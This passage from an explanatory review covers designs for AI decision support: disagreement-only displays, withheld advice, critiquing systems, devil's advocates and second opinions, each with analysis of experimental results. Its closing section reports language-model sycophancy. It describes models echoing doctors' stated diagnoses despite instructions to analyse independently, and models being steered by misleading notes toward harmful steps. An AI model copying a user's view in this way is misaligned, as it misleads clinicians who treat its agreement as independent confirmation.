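Participants were more confident when they rejected wrong advice than when they ended up with a wrong answer, but when they accepted right advice they were no more confident than when they made errors. Kokje and colleagues see this as scepticism towards advice that contradicts a judgment already made. They measured confidence only after the advice had contradicted a participant's judgment, so we can't tell whether participants would have been less sceptical of concurrent advice.

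The table divides the errors in the two advice blocks, as shares of all trials in each block.

| Error | Concurrent | Disagreement-only |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 2.12% | 0.90% |
| Shared error, so no message appeared | Counted as accepted wrong advice | 1.92% |
| Total | 7.70% | 6.83% |

### Whether overreliance fell

Kokje and colleagues conclude that showing advice late and selectively can reduce overreliance while increasing underreliance. The drop from 2.12 to 0.90 percent seems to support the claim about overreliance. The claim about underreliance fits the table poorly, because people also rejected correct advice on fewer trials in the disagreement-only block.

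The drop in overreliance depends on which trials are counted. The concurrent figure includes people who would have made the program's mistake on their own. In the disagreement-only block, these people never see a message because their answer matches the program's, so their errors aren't counted as overreliance.

The program was wrong on three of the 40 pairs in each block, or 258 trials across the 86 participants. The next table counts the wrong answers that matched the program's in four ways.

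| Measure | Concurrent | Disagreement-only |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all trials, without silent shared errors | 2.12% | 0.90% |
| Share of the wrong advice that people saw | 28% (73 of 258) | 16% (31 of 192) |
| Share of all trials, with silent shared errors | 2.12% | 2.82% |
| Share of all wrong predictions | 28% (73 of 258) | 38% (97 of 258) |

The first two rows favour the disagreement-only display and the last two favour concurrent advice. The 16 percent figure measures how often a message talks someone out of a right answer. The concurrent block has no equivalent figure because nobody recorded a first answer there. The figure is also based on 192 trials that all began with a right answer, so it leaves out the people who had found the pair hardest. An employer would want to know how many of the program's mistakes end up in the final decisions, and on that measure the disagreement-only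 display did worse.

Before seeing any advice, people in the disagreement-only block made the same error as the program on 25.58 percent of the pairs it got wrong. The messages raised that rate to 38 percent. In the concurrent block, people made the program's error on 28 percent of such pairs. This is only slightly above the unaided rate, which suggests that wrong advice misled few people there and that there was little overreliance to remove. The comparison is imperfect because people who expect a check may take less care over their first answer.

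The researchers' statistical model shows the same pattern. The odds of a right final answer in the disagreement-only block were about 1.5 times those in the concurrent block when the program was right, but about half as high when it was wrong. Kokje and colleagues note that the disagreement-only display does better if they exclude the shared errors. But they can exclude them only from that block, since nobody can identify the corresponding trials in the concurrent block, so the comparison is uneven.

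People who decide before seeing advice usually reject more of the wrong advice, but also some of the right advice. In this experiment, they instead followed more of the program's advice, both right and wrong. A message that appears only after a disagreement may look like an error alert, regardless of the instructions, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

The reversal is also uncertain, because each figure is based on only 258 trials. If the trials were independent, the gap of about 9 percentage points could plausibly be from 1 to 17. The real uncertainty is larger, because each person contributed three trials to each figure and the program was wrong on only nine different face pairs. The experiment also had no block in which people decided first and then always saw the program's answer, so it can't separate the effect of deciding first from the effect of hiding agreement.

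### Errors that produce no message

People's first answers were wrong more often on the pairs that the program also got wrong (26 percent) than on those it got right (11 percent). This produced 66 shared errors, whereas independent errors at the same overall rates would have produced about 30.

Those 66 cases made up more than a quarter of the errors remaining at the end of the disagreement-only block. Even someone who responded perfectly to every message would have left them uncorrected and scored about 98 percent. A message reporting agreement would hardly help, since it would confirm the mistake. Similarly, a safety net in breast screening warns a radiologist who has cleared a suspicious scan, but it gives no warning when the software misses the cancer too.

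To find errors that staff and the program share, an organisation needs a check that tends to make different errors. It could have a second person review a random sample of the cases where no answer was shown, or use a second program with different weaknesses. Of two equally accurate programs, the one that disagrees with staff more often will leave fewer shared errors, but staff will have more disagreements to resolve.

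### Withholding advice that may be wrong

Software can also withhold doubtful answers, usually those in which it has low confidence. Computer scientists call this selective prediction. A missing answer then means that the machine has no recommendation, whereas in a disagreement-only display it means that the machine's answer matches the person's.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested how 259 clinicians respond when software withholds some of its advice. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath, who could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and a chronic lung disease. They chose treatments for three cases without AI, then for six more with software that scored how likely each condition was. One group saw every score. For the other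 group, the software replaced its wrong scores with the message "the model defers to you".

The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which scores to withhold, and deliberately included enough correct scores to make up about 11 percent of those withheld. In real use, the correct diagnosis isn't known in advance, so software would make many more mistakes about which scores to hide. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a nearly ideal rule. The table covers only the conditions on which the software was mostly wrong.

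| | No AI | Wrong advice shown | Advice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the advice prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed needed treatments just as often when the software deferred as when it showed them a wrong score. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read the deferral as "no diagnosis", even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. The scores that remained on the screen may also have drawn attention to the other conditions.

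Everyone treated the cases without AI first, so practice or tiredness could explain part of the difference from that baseline. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used decision-support software at work and by 2 points among those who had. That comparison was exploratory, and the experienced users were also older and more often physicians.

A disagreement-only display might avoid this confusion, since the clinician has already answered by the time the software shows nothing. But if the software combines the two rules by also hiding low-confidence disagreements, a blank display could mean either agreement or low confidence. A clinician who always took it as agreement would be most overconfident in the hardest cases.

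Hiding doubtful advice may not be the right policy. In the fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), people gave AI predictions too little weight and made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy the study identified lets the AI decide the cases where it is confident and sends the uncertain ones to people, along with the AI's prediction. However, showing people the prediction added a negligible benefit over dividing the cases alone.

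### Rules that learn when to advise

A disagreement-only display shows advice whenever the machine's answer differs from the person's, whether or not the advice is likely to help. Numerical estimates are seldom identical, so the display would show advice almost every time. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, instead trained a model to predict when an algorithm's estimate would be more accurate than the person's. The model used the facts of the case, the algorithm's estimate and the person's first answer.

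In a test of the rule, 1,096 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk estimated the risk that each of 50 defendants would reoffend or miss their court date if released before trial. One group never saw the algorithm's estimate, another always saw it after answering, and a third saw it in randomly chosen cases. For the "learned" group, the rule chose when to show the estimate and did so in 37 percent of cases. The last group saw it only when the algorithm was more accurate than the participant, which requires already knowing the outcome.

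| | Never | Always | Random | Learned | Perfect timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear score | 0.560 | 0.578 | 0.578 | 0.622 | 0.653 |
| Quadratic score | 0.719 | 0.770 | 0.755 | 0.781 | 0.825 |
| Adopted differing advice exactly | Not applicable | 31% | 68% | 74% | 72% |
| Safe defendants rated high-risk | 53% | 38% | 39% | 23% | 20% |
| Risky defendants rated low-risk | 36% | 42% | 44% | 51% | 38% |

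The linear score is 1 minus the error, which is the distance between the estimate and the outcome (1 for a violation, 0 for none). The quadratic score is 1 minus the squared error. The learned rule beat constant advice on both scores, and participants using it performed about as well as the algorithm.

But the linear score exaggerates the benefit. About a third of the defendants violated their terms, so someone who answered "0 percent" every time would have scored about 0.67, more than any group in the experiment. Under the quadratic score, which doesn't reward that strategy, the learned rule beats constant advice by only 0.011.

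The same problem may explain the last two rows of the table. Noti and Chen trained the rule to show advice when the algorithm's estimate was closer to the outcome than the person's. Since most defendants commit no violation, the lower estimate is usually closer, so the rule would have shown advice mainly when the person's estimate was higher, which would push estimates down. People using the rule rated far fewer safe defendants as high-risk, but they rated half of the risky ones as low-risk. Whether this is an improvement depends on how a court weighs the two errors.

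Constant advice also made people's first estimates more like the algorithm's. People who never saw advice estimated zero in 10.5 percent of cases, and were more accurate than usual when they did. The algorithm never predicted zero, and people who always saw its estimates almost stopped doing so too. People continued to estimate zero under the learned rule. If staff come to imitate their software, they will disagree with it less often without making better decisions, and they will share more of its errors, which a disagreement-only display can't flag.

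The rule of Noti and Chen predicts whether the algorithm is more accurate, but not whether the person will make good use of the advice. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, target the final decision directly:

value of showing advice = error rate without advice − error rate with advice

Confidence measures how hard a case is, which is a poor guide to how much advice will help. Suppose people misjudge 40 percent of blurred images without advice and 38 percent with it, but 20 percent of sharp images without advice and 8 percent with it. A rule that shows advice when confidence is low would show it for the blurred images, where it reduces the error rate by 2 percentage points, and not for the sharp ones, where it would reduce it by 12.

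In existing data on spotting fraudulent emails, people were right about 79 percent of the time without advice and 76 percent when they always saw it. When the researchers applied their rule to these data, showing advice only on the roughly 30 percent of emails where it seemed most promising raised accuracy to about 81 percent. A rule based on confidence never did better than giving no advice.

The results with live participants were less clear. Two experiments with 545 people compared the rule with letting people request advice. The rule gave better results for noisy images, 80 percent versus 77, but made no significant difference for emails. People followed the advice on emails 85 percent of the time when the rule supplied it and 96 percent when they had asked for it. Those who asked presumably wanted help, so the gap doesn't show that asking made them more willing to accept the advice.

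### Whether rarer messages carry more weight

In Noti and Chen's experiment, people who were shown advice at random adopted it more than twice as often as those who always received it. Within the random group, people who happened to see less advice also followed it more. Noti and Chen call this a "scarcity effect". Following advice more often didn't by itself improve decisions, since the random group did no better than the group that always received advice, and did worse on the quadratic score.

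Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, found that the effect of sometimes withholding advice depends on how expert people think they are. Their 455 participants made eight financial decisions, recording a choice before each response from an AI adviser. For one group, the adviser twice replied "No advice available", at random. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions. People who rated themselves as financially skilled accepted it 53.3 percent of the time if the adviser had earlier withheld advice and 38.2 percent if it hadn't. Among everyone else, the rates were 68.1 percent and 73.4 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

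The self-rated experts also found the task less mentally demanding when the adviser sometimes stayed silent. The researchers attribute the higher acceptance to this lower demand, but they estimate that it explains only about 2 of the 15 percentage points. When the adviser stayed silent for the first group, it advised the comparison group to switch from one good option to another that was no better. Some experts may have lost patience with these pointless contradictions rather than with frequent messages, although the number of disagreements they had seen didn't predict how often they accepted advice later.

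*When not to help* (2025) simulates the longer-term effect. The simulated people made the right decision 91 percent of the time with well-timed advice, 85 percent with constant advice and 77 percent with none. But the model assumes that people lose interest when they receive needless advice, so the result can't show how real users would respond over months of work.

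## What the machine should say after the decision

When the software has reason to contradict a person's tentative decision, the designer has to choose what it displays. In most experiments so far, the software displayed its own answer, sometimes with an explanation. It could instead point out a gap in the person's reasoning, show evidence against their answer without offering another, or pass on someone else's opinion.

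The radiologist from the opening example has recorded "no collapse", but the software has found a small collapse at the top of the left lung. The table gives one possible message of each kind.

| Form of message | What appears on her screen |
|---|---|
| Bare alternative | "Small collapse, left lung." |
| Alternative with reasons | The same finding, an outline around a thin line near the top of the lung, and a note that no lung markings are visible beyond the line |
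| Alternative contrasted with her answer | "The normal lower lung fits 'no collapse', but the missing markings at the top fit a collapse better." |
| Criticism of her reasoning | "Your note covers the middle and lower lung. In an upright patient, free air collects at the top." |
| Counter-argument without a recommendation | "The faint line near the top of the left lung counts against 'no collapse'." |
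| Further opinion | "A second radiologist read this X-ray and found no collapse." |

The criticism in the fourth row is possible only if she has recorded her reasons as well as her finding. Recording her reasons takes time and gives her more work to defend.

### Critiquing systems

In the oldest of these designs, the machine criticises the person's plan. Miller (1983), in *Medical Plan-Analysis*, described ATTENDING, a program that took a doctor's plan for anaesthetising a patient and discussed its risks and the tradeoffs between them. Miller objected that programs that simulate a doctor's decision-making end up telling doctors how to practise medicine, and he expected criticism to have social, medical and legal advantages. At the time, teachers were trying ATTENDING with trainee anaesthetists.

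*Critiquing systems for decision support* (Irandoust, 2006), a survey for Canada's defence research agency, distinguishes critiquing systems from expert systems by their inputs. An expert system receives a description of the problem and produces a solution, while a critiquing system also receives the user's solution and produces a critique of it. A "differential" critic works out its own solution and reports where the user's differs, which is close to offering an alternative with reasons. An "analytical" critic checks the user's solution for known faults without needing its own.

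Analytical critics were attractive because expert systems were brittle, meaning they failed badly on cases their rules didn't cover. A program whose only rule is that free air rises in an upright patient can't diagnose a chest X-ray, but it can flag a radiologist's note that leaves out the top of the lung. If none of its rules applies, it displays nothing and the radiologist's finding stands. That is a milder failure than a confident wrong diagnosis, although she may take the blank screen as approval. A faulty rule does more damage than a missing one because it makes the program criticize correct work.

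Irandoust also repeats a suggestion that people tolerate criticism better from a computer than from a colleague, because no one else sees it. This advantage may disappear once an employer can read the log, since the freelancers followed good advice less often when an evaluator could count how many times they changed their answers.

The best-known tests of critiquing involved medical technologists identifying antibodies in patients' blood. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, gave one group a critiquing system and the other no decision support. Over four cases, the group with the system misdiagnosed significantly less often (p < 0.000005). The study did not compare critiquing with other kinds of help.

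*Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 2020), which appeared online long after the group began this work, describes a pilot study with 32 certified technologists that compared critiquing with automation. One version of the software completed parts of the analysis whenever the technologist asked. The other monitored technologists while they did the analysis themselves, and critiqued it as they went along. Technologists made 29 percent more errors with the version that completed parts of the analysis for them.

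The gap could have come from the criticism or from the technologists doing every step themselves. The criticism also arrived during the analysis, so a technologist could correct a step before building on it. A radiologist who learns of a problem only after recording her finding has more work to undo.

### Reasons that inform and reasons that persuade

If the machine shows only an alternative answer, the person learns only that it disagrees, which can be useful. In the earlier example of 100 X-rays, the radiologist was wrong on 25, and the software was right in 18 of the 30 disagreements. When an alternative appears, the chance that her finding is wrong rises from 25 to 60 percent. But if switching carries a penalty of 0.3, she switches only when that chance is above 65 percent, so she keeps all 30 findings and still gets 75 right.

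Suppose the designer adds a fluent explanation that is equally convincing whether the software is right or wrong, and she now switches every time. She gains 18 right answers and loses 12, ending at 81. That is an improvement, but it only matches the software's own score, and she now makes every error the software makes. The explanation overcame her reluctance to switch even when the software was wrong.

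To beat the software, she needs a message that moves her more when it is right. Let *R* be the number of disagreements in which the machine is right and *W* the number in which the person is right. If a new message raises the share of right advice that people adopt by *s*, and the share of wrong advice by *t*, then:

change in right answers = sR − tW

When *s* and *t* are equal, the message helps only if the machine is right in more than half of the disagreements. When *s* is much larger than *t*, the message can help even if the machine is right less often.

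In the hotel-review experiment, highlighting the words behind the verdict increased the gain from right suggestions by about 9 percentage points and the loss from wrong ones by about 2. In the dermatology experiment, the loss increased more than the gain. Among laypeople who decided first, a language model's explanation increased the gain by 4.8 points and the loss by 6.5. At those rates, the explanation would do more harm than good if the software's accuracy fell below roughly 58 percent.

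Whether reasons inform or merely persuade seems to depend on whether the person can check them. *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (Zhang, 2025), a dissertation based on several experiments, found that explanations pointing to features of the case reduced overreliance in easy decisions but not in hard ones. In the maze experiments, explanations helped most on the harder mazes, but a path drawn through a hard maze is quick to check by following it with a finger. A highlighted word in a hard text tells readers little unless they already know how to interpret it. The outline on the X-ray is easier to check for a radiologist than for a layperson, who may not know what it means.

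### Contrasting the machine's answer with the person's

Most explanations list everything in favour of the machine's answer. A contrastive explanation covers only what distinguishes that answer from the one the person had in mind. Philosophers call this answering "Why P rather than Q?", where P is the "fact" and Q the "foil". A decide-first design seems ideal for contrastive explanations, since the person has just told the software what Q is.

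Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tested whether the software needs to be given the person's choice. Their 628 online participants had to choose the best exercise for fictional people. One of these, Natalie, is 62, retired and does little exercise. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she likes group activities and being indoors. The AI suggested pilates, but a model trained on earlier participants' answers predicted that many people would choose resistance training.

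The software compared the two exercises on intensity, goals and preferences, kept only the points on which they differed, and had a language model put these into prose. The resulting explanation was that although resistance training may build more muscle, pilates does more for flexibility. A conventional explanation covered intensity, goals and preferences in turn without mentioning resistance training.

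The experiment had five conditions:

- no AI
- a conventional explanation
- a contrast with the predicted human choice
- a contrast with a choice picked at random
- a contrast with the participant's own choice, entered before the AI's suggestion appeared

Only the last of these was a decide-first design. If the participant had already chosen the AI's answer, the software showed a conventional explanation supporting it.

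People who saw explanations contrasting the AI's choice with the one they were predicted to make became better at the task on their own than people who saw conventional explanations, and their assisted decisions were no less accurate. Asking people to enter a first choice, instead of predicting it, made no significant difference to accuracy or learning. Participants also felt less competent, less autonomous and less connected to the AI when they had to decide first. Buçinca and her co-authors had expected this reaction, because software that comments on each finished decision can feel like micromanagement.

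If the result holds elsewhere, people can get some of the benefits of deciding first without having to do so. A person who reads "many people would choose resistance training" recognises their own thinking, learns what is wrong with it, and has no recorded answer to defend. But the meal experiment showed that designs with similar accuracy can differ in how much overreliance they produce.

The prediction also has to be accurate enough to be useful. People learned more from the predicted foil than from the random one, but the difference was only marginally significant. Buçinca and colleagues used one model of the average person for everyone, and suggest that a model fitted to each individual might do better. If a specialist makes unusual mistakes, asking her may still be the only way to find out what she thinks.

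### Comments on a plan the person has written

Many decisions have no single right answer that the machine can compare with the person's. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied investment, where a good portfolio depends on how much risk the investor can accept. The researchers built two assistants on GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. RecommendAI suggested which funds to buy or sell when the user pressed a button. ExtendAI first asked people to write down what they planned to trade and why. It then returned their text with comments inserted in bold, for instance on funds that overlapped or risks they had overlooked.

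The researchers instructed ExtendAI not to recommend particular funds, but it sometimes did in a trial run. A comment such as "this leaves you exposed to one region" hints at what to buy, so it is hard to criticize a choice without also suggesting an alternative.

Twenty-one people, nearly all with experience of such funds, invested on behalf of a cautious 40-year-old. They chose from 31 funds, first without help and then with each assistant in random order. Between rounds, they read invented news about the economy.

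| | RecommendAI | ExtendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the task | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Trades that reflect the AI's influence | 45% (trades the AI had suggested) | 23% (trades missing from the written plan) |
| Average increase in countries held | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Confident before seeing the result | 86% | 67% |
| Satisfied after seeing the result | 43% | 67% |
| Said it gave them new insights | 67% | 52% |
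| Preferred it | 11 people | 10 people |

The two influence figures aren't comparable, because RecommendAI's includes people who would have bought a suggested fund anyway, while ExtendAI's includes people who changed their plans for reasons of their own. The results also show little about which assistant led to better portfolios. ExtendAI users spread their money slightly better across countries, and RecommendAI users across industries, but both differences are tiny compared with the variation between people. The clearest contrast is in confidence. Twice as many RecommendAI users were confident before seeing their results as were satisfied afterwards, whereas the two shares matched for ExtendAI. But people rated their satisfaction after seeing two years of made-up prices, and a sensible long-term portfolio can lose money over two years.

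The interviews are more informative about switching. People who were still making up their minds when they asked ExtendAI for comments said the comments helped, while those who had worked out a full plan got little from them. Some of these plans may have been good enough to leave little to criticise, but some participants admitted to holding on to theirs regardless. One recalled treating the feedback as noise because "you just want to believe in your belief". Another looked for sentences that confirmed his strategy, and a third worried that such confirmation would make him overconfident.

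The request for a written rationale may therefore have worked against the comments that followed it. People spent about eight minutes writing, almost as long as the whole task took with RecommendAI, and they could ask for feedback only once, which encouraged them to finish their thinking first. Models much stronger than GPT-4o are now available and could give more specific criticism than the comments some participants found too general, but that wouldn't remove people's attachment to a finished plan. Several participants suggested entering one trade at a time with a single line of reasoning and getting a comment on it before moving on, similar to how the antibody software commented on each step.

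Zhang's work with airline pilots suggests that recommendations and continuous support are useful at different points in a decision. The pilots used a simulated system for choosing where to land when they can't reach their destination. If it displayed only a recommended airport, they had to review the recommendation before they could use it, which slowed them down. If it also kept them informed about the airports while they reasoned for themselves, the recommendation confirmed their own choice and they decided faster. Zhang concludes that a recommendation should come near the end of the process. Reicherts and colleagues found that comments help most before people have settled on a plan. Both could be right, since people can think about a comment while they are still deciding and then check their choice against a recommendation, but no experiment has yet varied the type of message and its timing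 separately.

### Arguing against every answer

A devil's advocate argues against a position whether or not they believe it is wrong. *Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared software in this role with software in two other roles. The 140 online participants sorted 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. They decided first, saw a message, and could then revise their choice. The model was 90 percent accurate for half of the groups and 65 percent accurate for the others, and the researchers told participants how accurate their model was. In a pilot, people working alone had scored about 80 percent.

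The "recommender" showed the category the model predicted and highlighted the words for and against it. The "analyser" highlighted the words for and against each category and marked the two most likely, but didn't choose between them. The "devil's advocate" highlighted only the words that counted against the participant's own choice and named one other category to consider. It did this even when the model's hidden prediction matched the participant's choice.

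With the 90 percent model, the recommender led to higher final accuracy and less underreliance than the other two. With the 65 percent model, the recommender led to the most overreliance and the analyser to the highest accuracy. The analyser's lead was statistically significant only over the devil's advocate, which again made people reject more correct predictions. Withholding the recommendation reduced overreliance on the weaker model, but it also kept people from benefiting as much from the stronger one.

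The overreliance figures need careful reading because Ma and colleagues counted every wrong final answer on an item that the model got wrong, including errors people had made before seeing any message and answers that differed from the model's. The 90 percent model was wrong on only two of the 20 news items, so its overreliance results depend on those two. The analyser and the devil's advocate never revealed the model's prediction, so a wrong answer in those groups can't mean that someone accepted a prediction they had been shown.

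Showing advice only when the model disagrees with the person does nothing about errors they share. A devil's advocate challenges those errors because it challenges every answer. When people and the weaker model had both initially gotten an item wrong, those who saw the analyser or the devil's advocate ended up right more often than those who saw the recommender.

In the radiologist's example, she and the software agree on 70 X-rays and are both wrong on seven of them. A devil's advocate would present a case against all 70 findings, 63 of which are right. If she then abandons a share *x* of the wrong findings and a share *y* of the right ones, she gains 7*x* and loses 63*y*, so she comes out ahead only if *x* is more than nine times *y*. She also learns less from the message than from a bare alternative. Because the message appears every time, seeing it leaves the chance that she is wrong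 at 25 percent. She can learn only from the quality of the argument, and she may well stop reading after a week.

Showing evidence for both sides avoids the constant opposition. Buçinca and colleagues cite a fact-checking experiment in which people relied less on a language model's wrong verdicts when it gave reasons why a claim might be true and why it might be false. For the X-ray, the software might note that missing lung markings suggest a collapse and that a fold of skin can produce a similar line. She would then know what to look for but would have to settle the question herself, so this approach suits people who can do that.

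### An opinion from another source

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested the effect of adding a second opinion to an AI's advice. They ran three experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 428, 516 and 336 participants, in which people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. The designs were concurrent, meaning the AI's prediction was on the screen from the start, so the second opinion served as a check on the AI rather than on a recorded first answer.

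In the first two experiments, a second opinion that was always visible reduced overreliance on the AI and increased underreliance. In the first, both effects were stronger when the second opinion contradicted the AI more often. Accuracy didn't change significantly, although people took longer and felt more confident in the decisions they got right. The second experiment labelled the opinion as coming either from another person or from another AI model. Whether the opinion agreed with the AI mattered, but the label made no clear difference.

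The researchers traced the lack of improvement to second opinions that contradicted the AI when it was right, so in the third experiment they let people choose whether to request one. Among everyone who had this option, the results were much the same as before. Among people who made at least one request, overreliance fell without a rise in underreliance, but only when the second opinion usually agreed with the AI. People who request a second opinion may differ from those who don't, so Lu and colleagues compared those who did with similar participants who never had the option. This reduces the influence of such differences but can't rule it out.

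After a tentative decision, the second opinion would break the tie between the person and the machine, leading the person to switch mostly when the machine is right. Suppose the radiologist can consult a colleague who is right 80 percent of the time and whose errors are independent of hers and the software's. On the 30 disputed X-rays, the odds start at 18 to 12 in the software's favour. If the colleague agrees with the software, they rise to 6 to 1, which is enough to overcome a switching cost of 0.3. If the colleague agrees with her, they fall to about 0.4 to 1 and she keeps her finding. On average she ends with 87 right answers, compared with 75 if she never switches and 81 if she always does.

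This depends entirely on the colleague being independent. A second program trained on the same images might repeat the first program's findings nearly every time. If she took their agreement as independent confirmation, she would switch on almost all 30 X-rays and fall back to about 81. A colleague who has already seen the software's answer could cause the same problem, so the hospital would have to hide that answer until the colleague had recorded a finding too.

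## When the machine has seen the person's answer

A second opinion is useful because it is independent. If a colleague reads the radiologist's note first and just repeats it, she learns very little from his agreement.

The software in the opening example can't copy her finding because it receives only the image. But a doctor who consults a language model often types in her own diagnosis along with the case. Language models tend to agree with a user's stated view whether or not it is right, which researchers call sycophancy. So even when the doctor decides first, the model's answer may just repeat her tentative decision, and she may mistake the repetition for confirmation.

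### What copied agreement is worth

Suppose the radiologist who is right on 75 of 100 X-rays gives her findings to software that would otherwise have disagreed with her on 30 of them. The table shows what happens if the software adopts her finding in none, half or all of those 30 cases, regardless of whether her finding or its own was right.

| Disagreements lost to copying | Cases of agreement | Chance that she is right when they agree | Her errors that the software could still correct |
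|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 90% | 18 |
| Half | 85 | 81% | 9 |
| All | 100 | 75% | 0 |

She sees only that the software agrees with her, so she can't tell which row applies. If it copies her answer half the time, it appears to support 16 of her 25 errors, compared with 7 if it never copies. A display that shows a message only when the software disagrees would show nothing for those 16.

Amin and colleagues measure the value of a machine's answer by how much it could improve decisions beyond what the person already knows:

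added value = value of both sources together − value of the person's information alone

A perfect copy of the radiologist's finding is exactly as accurate as she is, but its added value is zero.

Copied evidence can mislead even a perfectly logical person who believes it is independent, as Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show mathematically. In their model, a person has some initial evidence *d*₀, forms a hypothesis and tells a chatbot about it. The chatbot then provides an example *d*₁ that it generated from that hypothesis rather than from the real world. Averaged over the hypotheses people might enter and the examples they might get back:

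average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

Across many people, support for each hypothesis therefore stays the same, and the group gets no closer to the truth. But each person becomes surer of the hypothesis they happened to enter as they see more examples.

Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people recruited online, who tried to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants gave their guess to a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Between rounds, the chatbot gave them another sequence that was supposed to help.

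| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random from even numbers, ignoring the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 |

Participants did no better with the ordinary chatbot than with one told to confirm their guesses. They did best with random sequences, which ignored their guesses, and found the rule about twice as often as participants whose guesses the chatbot tried to contradict. This suggests that, at least in this game, evidence chosen independently of a person's guess helps more than evidence chosen to contradict it. However, the chatbot gave examples rather than opinions, and more people dropped out before the final confidence rating when the sequences were random.

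### A trial with 70 doctors

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders using a language model. An earlier trial had found that an ordinary chatbot didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnoses, although the model did well alone. So Everett and colleagues wrote a detailed prompt that made GPT-4 act as a diagnostic partner. It analysed the case, compared its analysis with the doctor's, commented on each diagnosis and invited further discussion.

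Seventy doctors in the United States, 39 of them still in specialist training, worked through up to six written cases in an hour. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, then chose a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. The 27 doctors in the machine-first group pasted the case into the system and could read its analysis before answering. The 43 doctors in the decide-first group answered using conventional resources such as Google and medical reference sites. They then pasted in the case along with their answers, read the system's response, and kept or revised their answers.

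Graders who didn't know where the answers came from gave the machine-first group an average of 85 percent and the decide-first group 82 percent after seeing the advice. The same decide-first doctors had scored 75 percent on their first answers, using only conventional resources. The model alone averaged 87 percent, which was not significantly different from either group with AI.

The machine-first group scored 3 percentage points higher overall (95 percent confidence interval −1.7 to +7.6). The researchers designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it can't rule out a smaller one. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient, the machine-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). Those parts were worth four marks per case, so the gap was about a third of a mark. This difference was a secondary result in a trial that the researchers call exploratory.

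The advice still helped doctors who had decided first. Their marks for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases (36 percent) and fell in 12 (8 percent). Marks rose by two or more in 29 cases, and all but one of the falls were by a single mark.

Doctors spent an average of 631 seconds per case in the machine-first group and 688 in the decide-first group, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers left out six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions, the decide-first average rose to 723 seconds and the difference became statistically significant. But all six came from the decide-first group, so removing them made the groups less comparable.

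### The list that was supposed to be independent

The prompt instructed the model to complete its own analysis before considering the doctor's answers. But the doctor had pasted the prompt and the answers into the same message, and a language model processes the whole message before it writes anything. The transcripts suggested that the model was using the doctors' answers, so Everett and colleagues checked 29 cases from each group.

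The researchers counted how often the model's list contained all three diagnoses that a decide-first doctor had initially given for the same case. This happened 3 percent of the time (1 of 29) in the machine-first group, where the model hadn't seen those diagnoses, and 48 percent of the time (14 of 29) in the decide-first group. For recommended next steps, complete overlap was 24 percent in the machine-first group and 52 percent in the decide-first group. The sample was small and covered only two of the six cases, but the difference in diagnoses is very large.

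The trial therefore changed both when doctors saw the advice and what it contained. The decide-first group may have scored lower on diagnosis and next steps because doctors stuck to their first answers, because the model gave them fewer new ideas, or both. The model listed five diagnoses, so when it repeated all three of the doctor's, it had room for only two others.

Copying a good doctor's answers could also have improved the model's list. The published score for the model alone comes only from the machine-first group, so we can't tell whether its advice to the decide-first group was better or worse. The groups also differed in how they saw the comparison between the two analyses, which was optional in the machine-first group and failed to appear in 10 percent of decide-first cases.

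The finding that both groups did better than doctors without AI still stands. But the trial doesn't show how a decide-first design would perform if the machine hadn't seen the doctor's answer, so its 8.9-point difference is weak evidence against deciding first.

### Good notes and misleading notes

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested how a doctor's notes change a model's answer. They used 61 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and eight models, varying the amount of reasoning before the answer to give 21 configurations in total. Each configuration analysed every case 20 times without notes, 20 times with expert notes and 20 times with misleading ones. The prompt told the models to do their own analysis and not to mimic the doctor.

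The expert notes listed plausible diagnoses, including the right one, and sensible next steps. To make the misleading notes, the researchers deleted the right diagnosis and replaced the next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might suggest, some of them dangerous.

The model's list shared at least three diagnoses with the expert's in 65.8 percent of runs without the expert's notes and 93.5 percent with them. The equivalent figures for next steps were 20.3 and 53.8 percent. Some overlap is natural when a competent model and a competent expert consider the same case, but the increase must come from the notes.

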